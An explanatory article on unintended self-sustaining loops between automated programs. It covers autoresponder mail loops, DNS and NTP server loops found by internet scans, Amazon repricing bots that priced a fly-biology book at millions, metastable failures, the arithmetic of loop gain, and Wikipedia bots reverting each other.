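# Unintended self-sustaining loops among bots and automated software systems

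## What makes a loop between programs sustain itself

A self-sustaining loop is a cycle of automated actions in which each action causes the next, so that it continues without further outside input. Many programs act only in response to something, such as an email, an error message, a rival's new price or an edit to a web page. Sometimes two such programs react to each other, and the exchange goes on although nobody asked for it.

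Such loops occur under various names in mail systems, internet servers, cloud services, online shops, Wikipedia and conversations between programs built on language models. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* that engineers have called the same pattern in overloaded systems a retry storm, a death spiral, a cascading failure or persistent congestion. Most of the outages they collected lasted hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

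### Two programs that always answer

The smallest such loop involves two servers, A and B, that each reply to an error message with another error message. A single stray error message that reaches A with B's address in the sender field starts the loop. A replies to B, B replies to A, and the exchange continues.

The stray message is the trigger, the event that starts a loop. It is gone almost at once, so trying to delete it a minute later would change nothing. The exchange continues because both servers follow the rule of answering errors. This rule is the sustaining effect, the feedback that keeps a loop going after its trigger is gone. Huang and colleagues treat persistence after the trigger's removal as the distinguishing mark of a metastable failure, an overload that the system's own reactions sustain. The distinction between trigger and sustaining effect also matters for repair. Brooker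 (2021) quotes Bronson and colleagues, who introduced the idea of metastable failures, as saying that the root cause is the sustaining loop rather than the trigger, since many different triggers can lead to the same failure.

Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, a search of the internet for server pairs of this kind, put the case in symbols. Every program has a response function, the rule that determines what it sends or does for each input it receives. Write A(x) for what server A sends when it receives x. If A answers x with y, and B answers y with x, then

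B(A(x)) = x

and the exchange has returned to where it began. Nothing in either rule will make the next pass turn out differently, so it never ends.

Pan and colleagues give an example of a longer cycle, between two servers of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates site names into network addresses. The first server receives an ordinary answer and replies "not implemented". The second replies to that with "format error", the first replies "server failure", and the second replies with an ordinary answer, which starts the four-message cycle again. Each server ignores one of the messages it sends, since the first does not reply to "not implemented" and the second does not reply to "format error". The loop continues because each receives only messages that it does answer. Testing either server against a copy of itself would not have revealed this cycle.

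A loop can also run forever without any message recurring exactly. Two DNS replies may carry different transaction numbers or addresses and still have the same effect on the receiving server. Pan and colleagues therefore grouped messages into classes by the fields that matter to the receiver, and looked for cycles among the classes. In the formula, x then stands for a class of messages.

This makes loops less of a coincidence than they look. Suppose there are only finitely many kinds of message, each program's reply depends only on the kind it has just received, and both programs always reply. Eventually one program must receive a kind it has received before, and from that point the exchange repeats. The programs themselves can end the exchange only if one of them receives a message it doesn't answer. Several old internet services are designed to answer every packet. Chargen returns arbitrary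 characters, Echo returns whatever it received, and QOTD returns a quotation, so in principle any two of these servers can form a loop.

If the programs in a loop don't stop replying on their own, the loop needs a bound, which is a limit that ends it whatever the programs do, such as a maximum number of steps, a time limit or a budget. The Internet Protocol has had one from early on. Each packet carries a counter, every router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and a router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. This stops a packet from circling endlessly among misconfigured routers, but it doesn't stop the loop between A and B, because each reply is a new packet with a full counter. A limit on how many requests a server will answer from one address does stop that loop. A slow scan cannot reveal whether such a limit exists, which is partly why Pan and colleagues had to test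 sampled pairs with live traffic.

### Gain

A and B exchange one message at a time, forever. Other loops fade, and some grow until a machine stops. The quantity that separates them is the gain, the average number of new triggering events that one event causes. Statisticians know it as the branching ratio, the central parameter in models of earthquakes, epidemics and financial trading in which past events set off later ones. If the gain is n, then one event has on average n direct offspring, n² in the generation after that, and n^k in generation k, as Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, sets out. Starting from 100 events:

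| Gain | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 59 | 35 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 120 | 249 | 619 |
| 2 | 200 | 3,200 | 102,400 |

A loop dies out if its gain, n, is below 1, persists if it is 1, and grows if it is above 1. Even with a gain below 1, a loop can take a while to die out. *Generating Functions and Stability Study of Multivariate Self-Excited Epidemic Processes* (2011) adds up the generations and shows that one event sets off, on average, n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n) further events. That is one further event at a gain of 0.5, nine at 0.9, and ninety-nine at 0.99.

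Gain measures growth per generation, so how fast a loop grows also depends on the time between generations. In Sornette's basic model, the growth rate equals (n − 1) divided by the average delay between an event and its offspring, where n is the gain. A gain of 1.2 therefore doubles the activity about every three and a half delays. An operator has little time to react if the delay is a second, but has time to discuss a response with others if it is a day.

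Because gain is an average, chance also affects whether a loop lasts, especially when the gain is near 1. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2013) notes that a random process started by one event is certain to die out eventually at a gain of exactly 1, and has only some probability of exploding at a gain above 1. This doesn't apply to servers A and B, because each message causes exactly one reply. But if the line between them loses one packet in a thousand and lost packets are not resent, the gain drops to 0.999. By the formula above, the "endless" loop should then last about a thousand messages on average, and an attacker who wants it to continue would have to restart it.

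Growth does not last either. Sornette observes that every epidemic wave begins with a gain above 1 and ends when interventions, changed behaviour or a shortage of people left to infect bring it below 1. A loop of programs stops growing when it runs out of disk space, bandwidth or money, or when someone watching loses patience and intervenes. For instance, a full link drops messages, and dropped messages cause no replies. These limits differ from a deliberate bound mainly in how early they take effect. An engineer can set a bound that stops the loop well before it does damage, while a full disk usually stops everything else on the machine too.

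The gain of a real system therefore changes over time, and a single figure for it can mislead. Sornette simulated a process with a gain of 0.65, interrupted by a burst at 1.35. Fitting it with the usual assumption of a constant gain gave a median estimate of 0.96. A reader would infer from that estimate that the system was always close to running away, when it actually ran away during the burst and was quiet before and after.

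### The Making of a Fly

The best-documented loop between two commercial programs involved a biology book. In spring 2011, a researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, published in 1992 and out of print. Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

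The next day both new copies were priced at nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of each other, and by the end of that day the more expensive one had reached $3,536,675.57. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, a seller named profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller named bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

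Call bordeebook's price P. After profnath's move, profnath's price is 0.9983 × P. After bordeebook's move, bordeebook's price is

1.270589 × 0.9983 × P ≈ 1.2684 × P

so a full round adds just under 27 per cent. After k rounds the price is P × 1.2684^k, and a tenfold rise takes log 10 / log 1.2684 ≈ 9.7 rounds. At one round a day the price doubled about every three days and gained a digit about every ten. The observed figures fit this almost to the dollar. From $2,198,177.95 to the peak of $23,698,655.93, on 18 April, is a factor of 10.78, which is what ten rounds produce. If the same factors had applied from the start, a climb to the peak from an ordinary price of around $135 would have taken some 51 rounds, or about seven weeks in which apparently nobody at either firm looked.

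Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to undercut the competition slightly. Eisen could only guess at bordeebook's reasons. His preferred explanation was that it did not own a copy, relied on its many good ratings to attract buyers, and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere if an order came in. The prices kept climbing only because each program was responding to the other. Against a rival who kept to $100, profnath's program would have moved to $99.83 and stayed there, and bordeebook's would have moved to $127.06 and stayed there.

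Each price change caused exactly one further price change, so the loop's gain was 1, as with the two servers. The loop would have been just as persistent if the two sellers' pricing factors had multiplied to exactly 1, but their product was above 1, so the price grew. *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011), a bookseller's commentary on the affair, describes underpricing and overpricing as the two shortcuts on which such programs rely, and reports that most prices fall quickly to the bottom, often to a penny. For example, two sellers who each undercut the other by 2 per cent multiply the price by 0.96 per round, which takes a $50 book down to a cent in about 210 rounds. Programs that reprice several times a day can do this in weeks. Downward spirals are presumably far more common than upward ones like the fly book's, but people rarely record them.

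On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Somebody had evidently noticed the problem but seems to have corrected the price and not the pricing rules, because Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. The old factors would not produce that figure (two rounds from $134.97 give $217, three give $275), so one of them may have changed.

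Eisen remarked that the programs had no built-in sanity check, but sellers can now have one. According to *Automate pricing*, Amazon's page on its repricing tool, sellers are asked to set a minimum price. A maximum is optional, and the tool can instead keep an offer from going significantly above recent prices. Pricing by simple rules remains widespread, and the effect of a price cap on a loop depends on what a program does when its rule yields a price above the maximum. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) included this choice in the experiment reported in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*. Participants used a simplified version of a commercial dashboard to assemble pricing programs from a handful of menus, which allow 67,068 distinct programs. One menu determines whether a program sets the maximum or the minimum price when its rule exceeds the cap. If it sets the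 maximum, two programs that outbid each other both reach the cap and stop. If it sets the minimum, the price falls to the floor and the climb begins again, so the cap limits the price but the loop continues.

### Loops that somebody wants, and storms that people make

Many loops run as their owners intend. A thermostat switches the heating on, the room warms, and the warmth makes the thermostat switch the heating off. Polling, in which a program asks another for updates every few seconds, looks similar but is not this kind of loop, because a timer triggers each query whether or not the last one got an answer.

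*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster manager that works like a thermostat, keeping a fixed number of servers active in a data centre. If several crash, it starts replacements until the number is right again, then stops. Engineers value such a component because it returns to a good state from any starting point. According to the paper, trouble arises when several are combined, because each part's response to a shock disturbs another part and triggers a correction there. The paper examines one such incident at a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept oscillating. The booksellers' programs fit this description fairly well, since each adjusted its own price relative to a rival's price that kept changing. Knowing that a loop was intended therefore doesn't tell us much about how it will behave once its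 owner connects it to someone else's.

Mass reply-all incidents look like these loops, but people keep them going. Bliss (2013), in *I Survived Bedlam3*, recalls a Microsoft mailing list with 13,000 names that produced an estimated 15 million emails in about an hour, most of them "Me too" or requests to stop replying to all. In November 2016 an IT consultant in the English health service emailed what she thought were fewer than twenty colleagues, but a software error sent the message to about 840,000 accounts. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017) puts the result at 500 million emails in 75 minutes. These incidents also have a gain, which on a list of 13,000 passes 1 as soon as more than one recipient in 13,000 answers each message to everyone. But the mail system only multiplied the copies, and a person decided to send each reply. People get bored, go home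 or realise what is happening, and a fixed response function doesn't allow for any of that.

Microsoft's *It’s Bedlam all over again…* (2006) describes an incident in which somebody sent a message to a list of 2,500 people, with the list itself as the sender, and then tried to recall it. All 2,500 mail programs automatically reported to the list whether the recall had worked. Each report went to all 2,500 recipients, producing more than six million deliveries without a single human reply. But a recall report does not trigger another report, so the automatic part of the incident was a single large burst rather than a loop.

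In a true loop, every step produces the next, which is often very similar. It is an open question whether this ever amounts to replication, in which something is copied and passes its variations on to the copies.

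## Automatic replies that answer each other: email and internet servers

Email depends on automatic replies. A mail server that accepts a message and then can't deliver it has to tell the sender, and a mailing list asks new subscribers to confirm that they meant to join. Templeton's *Autresponse Standards* also lists customer support systems, spam filters that ask unknown senders to identify themselves, and holiday notices. All of these reply to incoming mail automatically, so two of them can end up answering each other.

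### The holiday reply

Programmers knew by July 1985 that automatic replies could answer each other, when users of a Unix newsgroup discussed programs that tell correspondents their owner is away. Lauren (1985), in *Problems with automatic ("answering machine") mail responders*, started the thread by complaining that anyone who wrote to a mailing list might receive such notices from all over the network. The next day, Heddaya (1985) asked readers to imagine two people with responders who are both out of town. A user known only as dm (1985) also told a story in which this had happened in the early years of the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the internet.

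1. Someone adds a feature to their mail system that tells every correspondent they are on holiday, sends friends a message about it, and leaves.
2. One friend likes the idea, adds the same feature, writes back to say so, and leaves too.
3. The friend's message arrives at the first machine, which replies that its owner is away.
4. That reply arrives at the friend's machine, which replies that *its* owner is away.
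5. The second notice reaches the first machine, which replies again, and so on until one of the machines runs out of disk space.

A friendly message can start the loop, but only if both owners are away at once. If the friend were at home, they would read the first machine's automatic reply and do nothing. When both are away, each reply triggers one more, so the gain is 1 and the traffic never increases. But the machines store the messages they receive, so even a steady flow eventually fills a disk.

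dm gives no names, date or message count, and was retelling an older story, which may have improved along the way. The post is good evidence that people understood the hazard in 1985 and rather weak evidence for the incident itself. It also mentions one circumstance that made such loops milder elsewhere. On UUCP, another network of the time, machines connected only once every few hours. At one notice every three hours, two people who were both away for a fortnight would come back to about a hundred notices between them.

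Some responders already avoided the loop. Gross (1985), in *Automatic mail answerers*, pointed to the vacation program supplied with 4.2BSD, a version of Unix. It kept a record of the people it had answered and answered nobody twice, so an exchange with another responder would end after one notice from each side. Wayne, in the newsgroup thread, described a program that marked the subject line of every reply so that two copies of it would not answer each other, though this did not prevent loops with other responders.

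### What a mailing list does to the arithmetic

Answering each person only once helps less on a mailing list. Shaddock (1985) observed in the same thread that the first message would still set off every responder on the list. In Lauren's example, a message goes to 20,000 people, 1 per cent of whom have responders switched on, and draws 200 notices. As long as those notices go to the author, they stop after a single burst, because the author is a person and doesn't reply to them all.

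The burst becomes a loop if the notices go back to the list, which then sends a copy of each to every subscriber, including the other autoresponders. Some list owners make this likely by directing replies to the whole list instead of the author. Merlin (2001), in *Vacation email loop*, a discussion among users of the mailing-list program Mailman, thought removing this setting would prevent many of these loops but not all. Metheringham (2001) had seen autoresponders send mail back to lists that did not use the setting.

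If a mailing list has three responders that answer everything except their own messages, an outside message draws three replies. Each reply goes to the list and draws an answer from each of the other two responders, so the second round has six replies and the third has twelve. Round k has 3 × 2^(k − 1) replies, so the tenth round has 1,536, and the first ten rounds together have 3,069. With r responders, round k has r × (r − 1)^(k − 1) replies, and the gain is r − 1.

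| Responders on the list | Gain | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 48 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 324 | 78,732 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 1,280 | 1,310,720 |

With two responders, the exchange continues at two replies a round without growing. A list may therefore have no trouble while one subscriber is on holiday, loop at a steady rate when a second goes away, and generate more and more replies when a third does.

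Subscribers without responders don't affect the gain, but each receives a copy of every reply. On a list of 1,000 people, the 1,536 replies of the tenth round become more than 1.5 million deliveries. This copying also limits how much it helps for responders to remember whom they have answered. If each of the three responders answers each author once, they send at most nine replies, three to the outside message and six to each other's notices. In general, r responders send at most r² replies. Lauren's 200 responders could therefore send up to 40,000, and the list would copy each one to 20,000 people.

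### Loops on real lists

Most of the loops that list owners have written about are simpler than this and involve one autoresponder and the list software. In December 2001, Williams (2001) reported in *loops with "out of office/vacation" autoresponders* that a subscriber's holiday autoresponder had formed a loop with a new Mailman list, and that 5,000 messages had gone to members before anyone caught it. The figure could refer to separate notices or delivered copies. On a list of 100 people, 50 notices would produce 5,000 copies. Williams removed the subscriber, but a second loop then appeared between the subscriber's mail server and the list's command address. The autoresponder was apparently still running.

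ezmlm's *Stopping Mail Loops*, part of the manual for another mailing-list program, calls loops of this kind very rare. The software cannot easily prevent them, according to the manual, because a misconfigured responder writes a completely new message each time, which looks like any other post. Williams's experience was different. The same institution had suffered a similar loop a few months earlier, while a list that Williams managed for another community had never had one. Many people at the institution used the same mail program, Groupwise, so how rare these loops are probably depends a good deal on what the subscribers have installed.

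A moderated list can loop without its other subscribers noticing. Launchpad's *Infinite loops with Auto-Reply*, a bug report about Mailman, describes a person who returned from holiday to 3,500 messages, all saying that a message of hers was waiting for a moderator's approval. Her automatic responder had sent its notice to the list. Mailman held the notice for the moderator and sent her a message saying so, and her responder replied to that too. Moderation kept the notices off the list, but the messages about the delay kept the loop going. The report also attributes the loop to a misconfigured mail server on her side, though only at second hand. According to a comment on the report, later versions of Mailman limit how many automatic replies they send to one address in a day.

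These loops all have a gain of about 1, and their speed depends on the delay between a message and its answer. *Cascading Autoresponder Loops* (Woodhouse, 2002) quotes a message from a user named Benjamin Young, whose autoresponder replied to a system that opens a support ticket for each email. Young reported that whenever this happened, about 300 tickets arrived in ten minutes, or one every two seconds, until Young blocked the address.

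The number of messages in a loop can grow even when no mailing list multiplies the replies. Evermann (2001), in *mail loops*, described a subscriber who sent a command to a Mailman list and then went on holiday with the mail program Outlook set to reply automatically. For some reason, Outlook sent two notices for each message it received. Mailman could not interpret the notices as commands and returned an error message for each, and Outlook replied to the two errors with four notices. The number of notices doubled with every round trip, but it would have stayed constant if Outlook had sent only one per message.

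In the same thread, Von Rospach (2001) recalled a loop in which the message kept growing. The list program Majordomo and a former employee's automatic reply had been answering each other for more than three months. Majordomo kept replying that it did not recognise the command, and each reply from either side included the entire previous message. At first, the message was about 2 kilobytes, and each round trip took two hours and added 12 kilobytes. By the time Von Rospach found the loop by accident, the message had reached 90 megabytes and a round trip took eighteen hours.

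These figures are not quite consistent. At 12 kilobytes a round, reaching 90 megabytes takes about 7,500 rounds, but at one round every two hours, only about 1,100 fit in three months. Either the loop had run much longer than three months or each round added more than Von Rospach remembered. The messages grew in size but not in number, as with the booksellers' prices. The server refused messages above 100 megabytes, so the growth would eventually have stopped.

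A single automatic responder can create a loop by answering its own messages. In August 2022, an out-of-office responder belonging to an employee of RIPE NCC, which allocates internet addresses in Europe, replied to a mailing list. The list sent the notice to its subscribers, including the employee, and the responder replied again. González Berdasco (2022), in *Autoresponders*, counted 477 copies on that list and noted that the responder had started only when its owner was back at work. The list and the responder belonged to the same organisation, so there was little delay to slow the loop. Davies (2022), in *Apologies for spam*, apologised that afternoon for the notices, which are no longer in the archive.

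Something similar had happened in March 1993 on Usenet, a network of discussion groups. Dick Depew had written a program called ARMM to cancel anonymous posts automatically. Jargon File's *ARMM* explains that the program's test for anonymous posts also matched its own control messages. ARMM posted more than 200 messages to one newsgroup in a night, each with longer headers than the one before. Running either program on its own output would have exposed the fault, and would have been much easier than testing it against every other responder.

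### Bedlam DL3

The best-documented large case is the reply-all storm on Bedlam DL3, a Microsoft mailing list with 13,000 names. Bliss dates its start to 14 October 1997, when an employee wrote to the list asking to leave it. The storm is mostly known for what people did, but Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004), an account by Larry Osterman, lets readers separate people's replies from what the software added.

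Osterman assumes that 1,000 people replied to everyone, which gives 1,000 × 13,000 = 13 million deliveries. Osterman also assumes that a fifth of them had set their mail program to request a receipt for each message, so those 200 messages drew 200 × 13,000 = 2.6 million automatic receipts. On these figures, software produced a sixth of the 15.6 million messages. The total comes from round assumptions rather than a count, although others have repeated it as an estimate of the actual traffic. Like the recall reports in Microsoft's 2006 incident, the receipts were a single burst, not a loop.

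The loop came from a fault in the program that passed mail between servers. The program crashed on any message with more than 8,000 recipients, but only after it had delivered up to 8,000 copies. When it restarted, the message was still in its queue as undelivered, so it sent the message to the same 8,000 people and crashed again. Turning the program off didn't help, because the mail store held the messages and passed them on as soon as the program came back.

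Osterman's figure of 15.6 million excludes these repeated deliveries, so the automatic share was probably larger than a sixth, perhaps much larger. People triggered the crashes by replying to all for about an hour. Recovery then took two days, during which engineers had to repair the program and clear its queues. Even if everyone on the list had stopped writing immediately, the messages already in the queues would have kept crashing the servers.

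### Searching for servers that answer errors with errors

People discover email loops when they eventually open a mailbox. Two servers that exchange error messages may leave nothing for a person to read, so Pan and colleagues had to search for such loops. They studied nine services that use UDP, a protocol in which a program sends single packets without first setting up a connection. A server using UDP has little means of verifying a packet or its sender, according to CERT/CC's *Implementations of UDP-based application protocols are vulnerable to network loops* (2024). Three of the services are in common use: DNS, NTP (the Network Time Protocol, which sets computers' clocks) and TFTP (a simple protocol for transferring files). The other six, including Echo and Chargen, are legacy services from the early 1980s.

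Pan and colleagues learned how each DNS server responds on its own, then worked out which servers would keep replying to each other. They could not test every pair, because the 1.4 million servers that responded to them would make nearly a trillion pairs.

For each of the three common services, the researchers wrote between 23 and 30 messages by hand, mostly ones that a correct server should ignore, such as error messages. In January 2024 they sent these to about 2 million DNS servers, 1.7 million NTP servers and 149,000 TFTP servers, waiting at least ten seconds between messages to the same machine. The search probably missed some loops, because randomly generated messages would have triggered more kinds of response. However, random messages might also have crashed some servers.

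The DNS servers sent back 327,841 different messages and the NTP servers almost 8.5 million. The researchers clustered these by the fields that matter to the receiver and excluded clusters that came from 10,000 or fewer servers. That left 90 clusters for DNS, 55 for NTP and six for TFTP.

Next they tested how each server responds to messages from each cluster. They sampled up to five messages per cluster and sent them to all the servers. This also tested the clustering, because if the messages in a cluster are equivalent, a server that answers one should answer all of them. For DNS, this held for 88 of the 90 clusters.

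The results form a graph in which each node is a cluster of messages and each arrow lists the servers that answer the first kind of message with the second. A loop between two servers appears as a closed path on which the two take turns. For example, server A might be on the arrow from cluster c1 to cluster c2, and server B on the arrow from c2 back to c1. Searching the graphs for all cycles of up to four messages took less than ten seconds.

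A cycle in the graph is only a predicted loop, so the researchers tested a sample. For each of 45 cycles in the three common services, they picked 100 pairs of servers and placed a proxy, a relay they controlled, between the two servers in each pair. The proxy sent one message to start the exchange and then only relayed packets, at up to three per second for each server. If more than 25 packets went through, the proxy stopped and the researchers counted the pair as confirmed. Because all the traffic went through the proxy, they could end every loop they started.

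| Service | Servers in predicted loops | Sampled pairs confirmed | Estimated servers able to loop | Estimated working pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 140,334 | 70.1% | 98,374 | 1.01 billion |
| NTP | 86,469 | 95.2% | 82,318 | 3.47 billion |
| TFTP | 22,518 | 84.5% | 19,027 | 0.18 billion |
| Six older services | about 123,600 | 78.1% | about 96,500 | 1.56 billion |

The estimates add up to about 296,000 servers. For DNS, NTP and TFTP alone, the graphs predicted 5.3 billion possible pairs. In the samples, a weighted average of 87.9 per cent of pairs were confirmed, which puts the estimated total at around 4.7 billion.

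The proxy test can be wrong in both directions. In the DNS cycle with the lowest success rate, 84 of 100 pairs failed, but 83 of those exchanged hardly any packets, which suggests that in most of these cases a server had gone offline or changed its address since the scan. Passing the test doesn't prove that an exchange is endless either, because a server that cuts off only heavier traffic would still let 25 slow packets through.

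The total of 5.3 billion pairs is also less alarming than it looks, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of servers. If n servers all answer a certain error message with the same message, any two of them can loop, which makes n(n − 1)/2 pairs. About 76,000 NTP servers of this kind account for 2.9 billion pairs. A single fault in a widely used program could therefore produce more than half of the 5.3 billion, and a patch could remove those pairs if everyone installed it.

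### Where the faults were

The two DNS clusters that failed the test led to the largest group of DNS loops. Examples that contained a particular Facebook address drew far more responses than others from the same cluster. Pan and colleagues traced this mainly to censorship equipment in Iran, which inspects passing traffic and sends a forged answer when it sees a blocked name. It apparently does so even when the message is itself an answer. Two such devices, or one device and a faulty server elsewhere, can therefore keep answering each other. The two cycles involving this equipment include 98,669 addresses, 90 per cent of them in Iran.

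The phrase "servers able to loop" describes these addresses only loosely. The researchers tested three blocks of Iranian addresses and got the forged answer from 98.3 per cent of the addresses, although only 5.6 per cent were on the list of known DNS servers. Almost any address in the country might return the forged answer, so the study may have counted far too few addresses. It may also have counted too many pairs, because the equipment seems to be at the border, where traffic between two Iranian addresses would not pass through it. Excluding those pairs leaves 811 million in this group.

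The other loops had more ordinary causes. Some DNS servers answered one server-failure message with another, and the large overlap between the affected groups suggested that they ran the same faulty program. The NTP loops consisted entirely of error messages, and at least some matched a fault, disclosed in 2009, in older versions of the time server ntpd. The TFTP loops were also exchanges of error messages, even though the TFTP standard states that these should not be acknowledged. The six older services mostly behaved as their 1983 standards require, by answering whatever arrived.

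Correcting each protocol separately would not remove every loop. In a laboratory test, Pan and colleagues made a DNS server and a TFTP server loop with each other. Each treated the other's error message as a malformed message of its own protocol and returned an error. A few servers could also have pushed the gain above 1. About 1,900 Chargen servers, for instance, sent several responses to a single packet, as Outlook had done to Evermann's list, so the number of parallel exchanges could multiply.

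### Possible loops and loops in progress

The study measured how servers would behave if a suitable first message arrived, and the 296,000 servers were not looping when the researchers found them. Most of the billions of pairs have presumably never exchanged a packet, since two time servers on different continents have little reason to send each other an error. In *Loop DoS*, an announcement by the researchers' institute, CISPA, Rossow said that nobody was known to have used such loops for an attack, though it would be easy to do. The email cases, by contrast, did happen, and without anyone intending them, though they are few and often poorly recorded. Nobody seems to have measured how often servers fall into such loops by accident.

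Similar faults can become much rarer within a few years. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) reports a scan that found routing loops, in which a packet circles among routers until its hop limit runs out, affecting about 4.5 million devices, or 1.6 per cent of those scanned. In 15 address blocks belonging to internet providers, which researchers had first examined in 2021, the affected share had fallen from 11.04 to 1.43 per cent.

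Public sources cover the repairs for loops between servers better than the effect of those repairs. Pan and colleagues began informing manufacturers and network operators in December 2023. According to NCSC Ireland's *Loop Denial-of-Service (DoS) Report*, the Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security problems, has reported daily on affected machines in Ireland since 20 March 2024.

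CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security faults, listed 20 suppliers in its note on the loops, last revised in October 2024. Six had affected products, three did not, and the status of the other eleven was unknown. MikroTik had fixed its TFTP service. Broadcom had given its customers a patch for software used in older home routers, and had already removed the faulty component from newer versions. Microsoft would only consider a fix for a future version of Windows. Honeywell's affected products were out of support, and Zyxel did not plan to patch six old firewall models, so CERT/CC recommended replacing them.

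Owners rarely replace a device that still works, and the loops cause them no trouble until one starts. The ntpd fault had been public for more than fourteen years when Pan and colleagues ran their scan, and NTP servers still made up most of the pairs they found.

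## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Two programs can keep triggering each other without exchanging messages if both keep changing the same thing, such as the text of a Wikipedia page. Wikipedia volunteers run editing programs, known as bots, that correct spelling, undo vandalism, repair links and update the notices at the top of faulty articles. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) reports that bots made about 15 per cent of edits across all language editions in 2014. The English edition's list of past and present bots has 2,164 entries, according to *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026).

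The English Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to be harmless and useful, to have approval to edit articles, and to use their own accounts. A volunteer committee, the Bot Approvals Group, has reviewed proposals in some form since 2004. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how the group approves a bot for one well-defined task at a time. Owners must respond to complaints or risk losing approval, and any administrator can block a malfunctioning bot. Dozens of other editions have similar rules. Two tasks that each look harmless in a proposal can still conflict once both bots are running.

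### How two bots alternate, and how the page history records it

Suppose one bot changes x to y wherever x appears, and another changes y to x. Each bot's input is the page before its edit, and its output is the page after. Once both have edited the page, it returns to its original state. Each edit gives the other bot exactly one thing to correct, so the gain is 1.

As with polling, a timer usually starts each bot's visits to a page, but the bot edits only if the other bot has changed the page since its last visit. If one bot is shut down, the other makes at most one more edit and then has nothing left to undo.

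The two bots may also take a long time to respond to each other. An email responder replies when a message arrives, but a bot finds the other's edit only when it next visits the page, which can take a month. Such a loop can run for years without filling a disk or slowing a server, and it may leave only a few dozen edits, scattered among the many thousands that each bot makes elsewhere.

Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, so researchers can look for such exchanges afterwards. They compute a hash of each version, a short code that is the same whenever the full text is the same. If version 9 of a page has the same hash as version 7, whoever saved version 9 undid version 8 by returning the page to an earlier version, which is called a revert. The method works in any language without anyone having to read the articles.

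Comparing hashes also misses some reverts, because the whole page has to match. If somebody corrects a comma elsewhere on the page in the meantime, the hashes differ and the revert isn't detected. When one edit undoes several others, researchers have to decide whose edit it reverted. Tsvetkova and colleagues chose the first edit after the restored version, while Geiger and Halfaker describe keeping the last one before the revert.

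### Ten years of reverts in thirteen editions

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied whether bots conflict with each other less than people do. They used the complete edit histories of 13 Wikipedia language editions from 2001 to 2010, with some running into 2011. From 6,627 accounts that looked like bots, they confirmed 1,549, mostly by checking the accounts' user pages, and matched each to its owner. They treated bots with the same owner as a single bot and excluded reverts between a bot and its own operator.

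| Who reverts whom | Average reverts per account | Reverts as a share of edits | Pairs with reverts in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots, English | 105 | 0.2% | 46% |
| Bots, Portuguese | 185 | 0.6% | 57% |
| Bots, German | 24 | 0.4% | 43% |
| People, English | 3 | 7.9% | 9% |

The averages in the first column attracted most of the attention. A University of Oxford announcement misread them, saying the English bots' average was three times the human one. Three is the human average itself, and the bots' average is about 35 times as high. But bots also edit far more than people. Relative to the number of edits, people on English Wikipedia reverted each other about forty times as often as bots did. Adjusting for the number of edits also shrinks the gap between Portuguese and German bots, from nearly eightfold to one and a half times.

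The last column is harder to dismiss. About half of the bot pairs had reverted each other in both directions, whereas reverts between people are usually one-sided. To study this, Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair over time and calculated three measures. Below, r₁ is the number of times the first bot reverted the second, and r₂ is the number of times the second reverted the first.

- Latency is the average of log₁₀ Δt, where Δt is the time in seconds between one revert and the next. A latency of 6.4 corresponds to about a month.
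- Imbalance is |r₁ − r₂| / (r₁ + r₂), the share of reverts that went unreciprocated.
- Reciprocity is the number of turning points divided by (r₁ + r₂ − 1). A turning point occurs when the next revert comes from the other bot.

If two bots strictly alternate for 41 reverts, one makes 21 and the other 20. The imbalance is 1/41, or about 0.02, and the reciprocity is 40/40 = 1. If one bot makes all 41 reverts, the imbalance is 1 and the reciprocity is 0.

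Bot pairs typically took about a month between reverts. Human pairs had typical intervals of two minutes, a day and a year. According to the paper, the bots are slow because they work through articles systematically and because a rule usually limits them to one edit every ten seconds.

The researchers then sorted all pairs with more than five reverts into four groups by these measures. On English Wikipedia, 52 per cent of bot pairs fell into the two more balanced groups, compared with 42 per cent of human pairs. On Japanese Wikipedia the figures were 67 and 35 per cent. One of their two statistical checks indicated that the data do not form clear clusters, and they used the groups only for comparison.

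"Even Good Bots Fight" concluded that well-meaning bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", which wastes resources and can leave an article at an impasse. It attributed this to the way Wikipedia organises its bots, whose owners work separately and have no formal mechanism for coordinating. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, for instance from the English article on Estonia to the Portuguese one. In 2013 many editions began to take these links from a shared database, Wikidata, and the paper says that the conflict had probably ended.

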